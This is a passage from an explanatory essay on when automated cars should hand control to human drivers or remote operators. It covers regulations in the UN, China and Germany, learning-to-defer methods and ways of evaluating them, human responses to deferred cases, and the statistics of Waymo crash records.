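| Awake | Hard shoulder | 5.1 | 8 | 6 |
| Awake | Traffic lane | 5.6 | 8 | 15 |
| Asleep | Hard shoulder | 6.6 | 8 | 6 |
| Asleep | Traffic lane | 13.8 | 8 | 15 |

The car should send a request if the driver is awake. If the driver is asleep, it should stop immediately where there is a hard shoulder, and otherwise continue slowly through the roadworks until it finds a better place to stop. Under the UN rules, the car would send a request in all four cases, then stop if nobody responded. That fixed order is sometimes worse, but it doesn't depend on an estimate of $q$ or of anyone's chance of error, and an inspector can test it on a track.

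Where the car stops matters because other drivers have to avoid it. A driver approaching at 130 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 163 metres to stop, and may not see a car stopped just past a bend from that far away. The UN regulation requires the car to stop in the safest place achievable in the circumstances, and it allows the system to operate above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the manoeuvre. A system limited to 60 km/h that cannot change lanes may stop in its own lane.

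China's rules appear stricter on this point. Caixin's *China Raises Safety Bar for Level 3 Autonomous Cars* (2026) reported that the February draft required a car to move out of the way of traffic before stopping if the driver ignored the request to take over. According to Sun Hang, the final standard has a similar goal for a Level 3 car: to reach the roadside without obstructing traffic. A Level 4 car has to reach a safe area, which he called a higher requirement. A car that has lost its steering might be unable to reach either place.

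### Level 3 cars on sale in late 2026

Mercedes-Benz and BMW both sold Level 3 systems in Germany and have since refocused on Level 2. Mercedes offered Level 3 in the S-Class and the electric EQS, but the revised S-Class no longer has it, the news agency dpa reported in November in Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Wo Deutschland beim automatisierten Fahren steht* (2026). The article does not make clear whether buyers can still order it in the EQS. BMW dropped Level 3 from the updated 7 Series, probably because too few customers wanted a system that worked only at low speeds.

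Both companies are now promoting hands-free driving at Level 2. Mercedes plans to introduce it on motorways in Germany and the United States from the end of 2026, with automatic lane changes and, in Germany, speeds of up to 130 km/h. On a test drive, a dpa reporter watched the car overtake repeatedly while the driver's hands lay in his lap. BMW's newest models allow hands-free driving on selected motorways.

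In China, two Level 3 models received conditional approval in 2025, according to 经济参考报, but approval alone does not mean that private buyers can use the system. Xiong expects Level 3 cars to reach the market gradually once the standard takes effect in 2027. Ji was more optimistic in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), predicting large-scale use between the second half of 2026 and 2027.

The German makers' return to Level 2 gives drivers a system that works at higher speeds, but it moves the hardest part of deferral back to the driver, who may have to notice a coming failure after an hour of watching the machine drive well. Here too, the car could use a learned estimate of the machine's errors to alert the driver when to watch more closely.

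### Advice from a distance

A robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat, so when it cannot determine how to proceed, it may contact a person in a control room. SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which that person gives information or advice, from remote driving, in which they steer and brake. With remote assistance, the car might send camera images of roadworks, and the person would tell it which side of the cones is open while the car still does the driving.

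Here the machine defers one decision instead of the whole task. The formula of Wilder and colleagues fits this case better than a handover, because the machine acts last. Suppose the machine has a 60 per cent chance of picking the correct side and the remote person has a 90 per cent chance. Asking is worthwhile if the penalty for the delay is less than 0.3 on the same scale. The machine can also reject advice that its sensors contradict, such as an instruction to drive into a lane where a worker is standing. If it catches half of the person's mistakes and never rejects good advice, it follows bad advice in only 5 per cent of cases.

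Remote advice also works better than remote driving when the connection is poor. If the video freezes, a remote driver loses control of a moving car, which is the danger Brettin and colleagues wanted to limit. A robotaxi waiting for advice can stay where it is or continue with the information it already has. Some Chinese rules go further than advice. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, Chongqing's legislation, in force since November 2026, expressly includes a remote safety officer taking over a vehicle.

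The number of people available limits how often cars can request help. Shanghai's rules for test and demonstration vehicles require one remote safety officer per car by default, or at least one for every three cars if special approval is given. If each car needs help for 2 minutes an hour, at independent times, a car that shares its officer with two others will find the officer busy about 7 per cent of the time. If it shared the officer with 29 others, that figure would be 63 per cent. Real requests would also bunch together, since a power cut that puts out the traffic lights could leave every car in the district needing help at once.

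Waiting for an answer is safe only if the car has stopped somewhere safe. On a quiet street, a minute's delay may do little harm. On a level crossing, in rising floodwater or across the exit of a fire station, standing still may be the most dangerous choice, so the machine must be able to move the car away without help. Shanghai requires operators to send staff to a stranded driverless car within 15 minutes. If the blocked lane carries 1,500 vehicles an hour, 375 would reach the blockage in that time. For a robotaxi, $L_S$ therefore has to include the expected wait as well as the risk at the moment of stopping.

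### Keeping the person at the wheel

The Toyota Research Institute favoured the opposite division of control in 2023. Avinash Balachandran, who directed its work on interactive driving, told reporters that people should be in control most of the time so that they don't lose focus. Axios' *Dividing work between humans and AI* reported that the computer would either assist unnoticed or take over only when absolutely necessary.

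As a deferral rule, this makes the person the default. The machine steps in when

$$L_H(x)-L_M(x)>k$$

where $k$ is a margin that prevents needless interventions. The machine needs no time to put down a book, so it can wait until the person is visibly drifting out of the lane instead of predicting the mistake many seconds ahead. It still has to avoid false alarms, because braking or steering against a driver who has seen something the sensors missed could cause a crash.

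Whether this division is safer depends partly on how much of the driving is difficult. Suppose that on the motorway the machine makes 1 error per 1,000 decisions and the person makes 2, while at wet roadworks an alert driver makes 30 and one who has just taken over makes 40. Suppose also that a machine monitoring the person prevents a quarter of the person's errors. The table shows the remaining errors per 1,000 decisions.

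| Share of decisions at roadworks | Machine drives the motorway, person takes over at roadworks | Person drives throughout, machine steps in |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.9 | 3.6 |
| 1% | 1.4 | 1.7 |

On the difficult route, but not the easy one, keeping the person alert prevents more errors than the machine's better motorway driving does. The result would change if the machine prevented more errors, or if steering for hours made drivers tired.

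Balachandran also wanted the system to make people better drivers, and compared it with spell checkers, which reduce mistakes without necessarily teaching anyone to spell. *Cyber Racing Coach* later tested that aim. A Level 3 system works against it by leaving the driver with less practice. A car can still use both approaches, since automatic emergency braking stays on after a UN-approved system hands over control.

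## Testing whether the division makes driving safer

The last comparison used invented error rates. A manufacturer choosing between the two arrangements would have to measure the real error rates and decide what to compare its system with. A deferral system can do better than a weak alternative and still do worse than a person who drives the whole time.

### What to compare the system with

A deferral system should score better overall than the person driving alone, the machine driving alone, and a rule that hands control to the person whenever the machine's confidence falls below a threshold. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) describes the threshold as the simplest way to divide cases, so a more complicated rule is worth having only if it does better. The score must count interruptions and needless stops as well as crashes, or a car could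 get a perfect score by never moving.

Another useful comparison is a system that hands over control as often as the algorithm does but at random, because it shows how much of any gain comes from choosing the right cases. A test could also include a car that never takes the decision away from the person. *Should I stay or should I show?* describes such a system, in which the human always decides and the algorithm only chooses what information to show them.

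The table uses the same five equally common situations as before: wet roadworks, an unmarked junction, fog, a motorway by day and a motorway late at night. It shows each rule's average error when it must hand over a fixed share of these situations. Before rounding, the average error is 5.22 per cent for the machine alone and 4.04 per cent for the human alone.

| Coverage (share the machine keeps) | Deferral rule (%) | Confidence threshold (%) | Random handovers (%) |
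|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (machine alone) | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| 80% | 4.2 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 3.6 | 4.0 | 4.7 |
| 40% | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| 20% | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.3 |
| 0% (human alone) | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

At 40 per cent coverage, the deferral rule and the threshold hand over the same cases, so a test at that level alone would show no benefit from modelling the person. At 80 per cent, the threshold does no better than random handovers, because it hands the person the foggy cases, where they are almost as likely to err as the machine. A fair test therefore needs results at several levels of coverage.

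These figures don't include a penalty for handing over. If each case handed over adds a penalty of 1 percentage point, the deferral rule's best total rises to 4.0 per cent, almost the same as for a person who drives throughout. The human-only figure also has to come from people who drove the whole way, since somebody who has just taken over may drive much worse.

### Why the cases handed over look bad

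A good rule gives people the cases that the machine finds hard, and many of those are hard for people too. A simpler check, comparing how people do on the cases they receive with how the machine does on the cases it keeps, could therefore be misleading.

In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used a model to judge whether photographs from motion-triggered cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. The model deferred about 1 per cent of the photographs. It was right on 97.8 per cent of those it kept, but would have been right on only 57.7 per cent of those it deferred. The researchers then showed 198 people 80 of the deferred photographs, chosen so that the model was right on exactly half. With no information from the model, people were right 58.4 per cent of the time, which is far below the model's accuracy on the photographs it kept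 but better than its 50 per cent on the same 80.

In a car, crashes could likewise be more common after a handover than on the motorway with the machine in control, even if every handover had made the car safer. The useful comparison is between what happened after the handovers and what would have happened in the same situations without them.

Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems*, turn this into a measure. If the system defers $n_1$ cases out of $n$, the average effect on those cases is

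$$\tau=\frac{1}{n_1}\sum_{i\,\text{deferred}}\big(\mathbf{1}[m_i=y_i]-\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)=y_i]\big)$$

which is the person's accuracy on them minus the machine's. The whole system's gain over the machine alone is smaller, at $\tau\,n_1/n$.

The two figures differed widely in an experiment with distorted photographs. Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues (2023), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people were right on 84.5 per cent of the photographs that a model deferred to them. The model would have been right on 60 per cent of these, so $\tau$ is 24.5 points. Across all the photographs, the team was right 80.0 per cent of the time and the model alone 75.8 per cent, a gain of 4.2 points. These results are consistent with the model deferring about 17 per cent of the photographs, since 17 per cent of 24.5 is 4.2. A car that defers one decision in a thousand would show almost no overall gain even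 if each handover helped a great deal, so a manufacturer should report both numbers.

Palomba and colleagues applied the measure to seven deferral methods, including the original softmax and its two repairs. When the machine kept 90 per cent of cases, the best method raised accuracy on the deferred ones by 26.5 points for CIFAR-10 photographs and 29.5 points for tweets sorted for hate speech. The gain for galaxy photographs was 9.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance after allowing for the number of comparisons. For chest X-rays, deferring raised accuracy by up to 26.2 points for male patients but had no clear effect for female patients. A test of a car could also measure the effect separately for day and night, or for new and experienced owners, though each split would leave fewer handovers in each group.

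This calculation needs the machine's answer for every deferred case. A car can record which lane the machine would have chosen at the roadworks, and somebody can check later whether that lane was open, but the car can't record how the machine would have driven for the next ten seconds, because the person's steering has put the car in a different position.

### Using the cases near the threshold

When the machine's answers on deferred cases are missing, Palomba and colleagues use a method called regression discontinuity. Most deferral rules give each case a score $K$ for how much better the human is likely to do, and hand over when the score reaches a threshold $\kappa$. Cases just above and just below the threshold are nearly alike, except that the person handles the first group and the machine the second. If $T$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the effect of deferring at the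 threshold is

$$\tau_{\text{RD}}=\lim_{k\downarrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]-\lim_{k\uparrow\kappa}\mathbb{E}[T\mid K=k]$$

Suppose the machine errs in 6 per cent of cases just below the threshold and the person errs in 4 per cent of cases just above it. Handing over to the person then cuts errors by 2 percentage points in cases near the threshold. The estimate doesn't apply to cases far from the threshold, where deferring may matter most.

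If only errors count, the best threshold is the point where the person and the machine are equally good, so the effect there should be about zero even when deferral is useful. If each handover carries a penalty, the effect at the best threshold should equal the penalty. In tests on artificial data, the effect was −35.6 points when the machine kept 20 per cent of cases and +48.5 points when it kept 60 per cent. The system was most accurate between 40 and 50 per cent, where the estimates were indistinguishable from zero. Most of the estimates on real data were too uncertain to be useful, partly because the test sets were small.

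The method assumes that the accuracy of both the person and the machine changes smoothly around the threshold. Data can contradict this assumption but can't prove it. The researcher also has to know at least how the system ranked the cases. In a car, the estimate would be misleading if the machine also slowed the car at the threshold, because it would combine the effects of switching drivers and driving slower.

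Both measures also assume that handing over one case doesn't affect the result of another. This is doubtful during a drive, because somebody who took over five minutes ago may still be alert at the next junction. A randomised trial could avoid the problem by giving some drivers the deferral rule and others a simpler rule, then comparing the outcomes of all their driving, which would include any effect of one handover on the next.

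### What recorded answers take for granted

Researchers often test deferral on a dataset in which people have already answered every case, and calculate the result of choosing between those answers and the machine's. Leitão and colleagues, who work on detecting payment fraud, argue that deferral methods assume several things that real systems lack.

One requirement is a human answer for every training case. Nguyen and colleagues have since trained a deferral rule with 70 per cent of the human answers missing, and *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) also addresses the shortage. But the objection is partly about which answers are missing, because a system in use collects human answers only on the cases it defers, and these differ from the rest. Drivers' own takeovers bias a driving log in a similar way. Leitão and colleagues conclude that such a system can't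 simply be retrained on its own records.

Standard methods also assume that people can take any number of cases. Alves and colleagues later added limits for each person and each batch of work. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) also allows for limited capacity but assumes that people always judge correctly. A driver's capacity is limited differently, since a sleeping driver can take no cases.

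A further assumption is that the right answer is known whether the person or the machine acts. But if a fraud analyst declines a purchase, nobody finds out whether it was fraudulent, and if a driver brakes for a pedestrian at the kerb, nobody finds out whether the pedestrian would have stepped out. Gao and colleagues' method learns from the results of actions instead of from right answers, but Leitão and colleagues point out that it still needs a human decision for every training case.

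Finally, the methods assume that people and their surroundings stay the same, an assumption that Mou, Dang and their colleagues relax. Most of these responses address one or two of the problems, but a car would face all of them at once.

### How people respond to being handed a case

Recorded answers also show only how people decide when working alone. They may decide differently when they know a machine has passed them the case.

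Bondi and colleagues tested this by varying what people saw with each deferred photograph: nothing, a note that the model had deferred, the model's prediction, or both. People were right 61.9 per cent of the time with only the note and 58.4 per cent with nothing. The researchers suggest that the note made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. Showing the prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2 to 57.8 per cent on average. When the model was wrong and people saw only its prediction, they were right 41.9 per cent of the time, worse than guessing.

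A takeover request that added "left lane probably open" would include a prediction of this kind, even though the machine's confidence was too low for it to act on that prediction itself. The driver might do better with a request that leaves the prediction out.

Hemmer and colleagues found no such benefit from telling people that the model had chosen their photographs. Of their 196 participants, those who were told were right 84.5 per cent of the time and those who weren't told were right 83.7 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. People who received random photographs were right only 67.1 per cent of the time, so nearly all the improvement came from giving people photographs that suited them. The researchers attribute part of the improvement to people's greater confidence in their own ability. But participants rated their confidence after the task, so they may have felt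 more confident because they had found the photographs easier.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found that the message could do harm. They asked 259 clinicians to treat patients who might have any combination of three illnesses. One group saw all of a model's predictions. For the other group, the system hid the wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed "the model defers to you" in their place. The table gives the results for predictions that were wrong or that the system would have hidden.

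| What clinicians saw | Treatment decisions that were right (%) | Needed treatments missed (%) | Needless treatments given (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 31 | 40 |
| The model's predictions | 50 | 41 | 55 |
| "The model defers to you" | 55 | 42 | 41 |

Hiding bad predictions prevented the extra needless treatments, but clinicians still missed more illnesses than they did without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction about an illness as a sign that the patient didn't have it, although they had confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean that. In a less formal comparison, missed treatments rose 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and 2 points among those who had.

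Drivers could make a similar mistake if the car's display highlighted some hazards and left out others. A driver who took over might look for the highlighted lorry and miss the cyclist beside it. This is only an analogy, since nobody in these three experiments had to steer or respond within seconds. But the experiments show that a test can't safely use a human error rate measured on people working alone. A car has to tell the driver about a handover, so the error rate should be measured on drivers who have just received the same takeover request, including some who are new to the system.

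### How many clean handovers are enough

Serious failures should be rare, so a test may end without any. Suppose each handover fails with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of no failures in $n$ handovers is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

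After 300 handovers without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 handovers if none fail, and more if any do.

| Failures in the test | 95% upper bound | Handovers needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 47,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 63,000 |

The handovers also have to be independent, and 1,000 handovers from each of 30 drivers are not. If one driver in 20 responds dangerously to requests to take over, a group of 30 has a 21 per cent chance of including no such driver, however many handovers each person completes. A major software update could also make the earlier results irrelevant.

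Comparing two systems takes still more data, as with the junction crashes earlier. A standard test would need about 235,000 handovers with each deferral rule to distinguish a failure rate of 2 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 10,000. Simulated drivers can easily supply that many handovers, as in the lane simulations, but they can fail only in ways somebody has programmed.

The same arithmetic applies to crashes per mile. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports no crashes with serious injuries in three of them up to June 2026. The table compares the upper bound in each city with the company's estimate of the human rate there.

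| City | Driverless miles (millions) | Serious crashes expected at the human rate | Upper bound per million miles | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 10.1 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The company lists a 100 per cent reduction in all three. The evidence is strong in Los Angeles, but in Atlanta, cars as dangerous as human drivers would still have a 15 per cent chance of having no serious crashes.

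### Will people have anything left to add?

The same analysis covers 271.3 million driverless miles across all of Waymo's cities. The company found 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, or 82 per cent fewer. If machines are already this much safer, handing control to a person might seem like a mistake in nearly every case.

Independent evidence also favours the machine, though by a smaller margin. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police than human drivers did (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) reports that the reduction was 76 per cent in Phoenix and 35 per cent in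 San Francisco, but that in Austin, where the sample was small, the cars' crash rate was 4 per cent higher than that of human drivers. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) adds that inconsistent US data make accurate comparisons difficult.

These results are a good reason to let the machine drive by default on the streets they cover. They can't show who should drive through a particular roadworks closure, because closures are such a small part of the total that even a serious weakness there would barely change the average. Suppose closures make up 0.1 per cent of the miles, or about 271,000 miles, and people have 10 injury crashes per million miles there. If the machine were three times as dangerous as people at closures, it would have about 8 crashes there instead of 3. The record contains about 182 injury crashes, so bringing the machine up to the human standard at closures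 would improve the overall reduction by only about half a percentage point.

The advantage varies by type of crash. Waymo reports 96 per cent fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48 per cent fewer rear-end injury crashes. The human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so it doesn't apply to roadworks on a motorway. It describes the average driver, including drunk or drowsy ones, rather than the person in the car.

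A machine that outperforms a person overall can still gain from that person's help, as the model did in the experiment by Hemmer and colleagues. A broader review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), seems to point the other way. It combined results from 106 experiments and found that teams did worse on average than the better of the two members alone. Teams tended to do better than that member when it was the human and worse when it was the AI. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent and the team scored 69, which was below the AI's score. On the birds, people alone scored 81 per cent and the team scored 90.

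But in more than 95 per cent of the systems reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. People who were worse than the AI were probably also poor judges of when to overrule it. Under a deferral rule, they no longer make that judgement. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues found a small average gain in those, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain or even a loss.

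As machines improve, though, the person will outperform the machine in fewer situations. If the machine's error rate at wet roadworks fell from 8 to 2 per cent, a driver who errs 4 per cent of the time after a long warning should no longer take over there. Rarer handovers would also be harder to test. If a car handed over once every 10,000 miles, collecting 30,000 handovers would take 300 million miles, more than all the driverless miles in Waymo's analysis.
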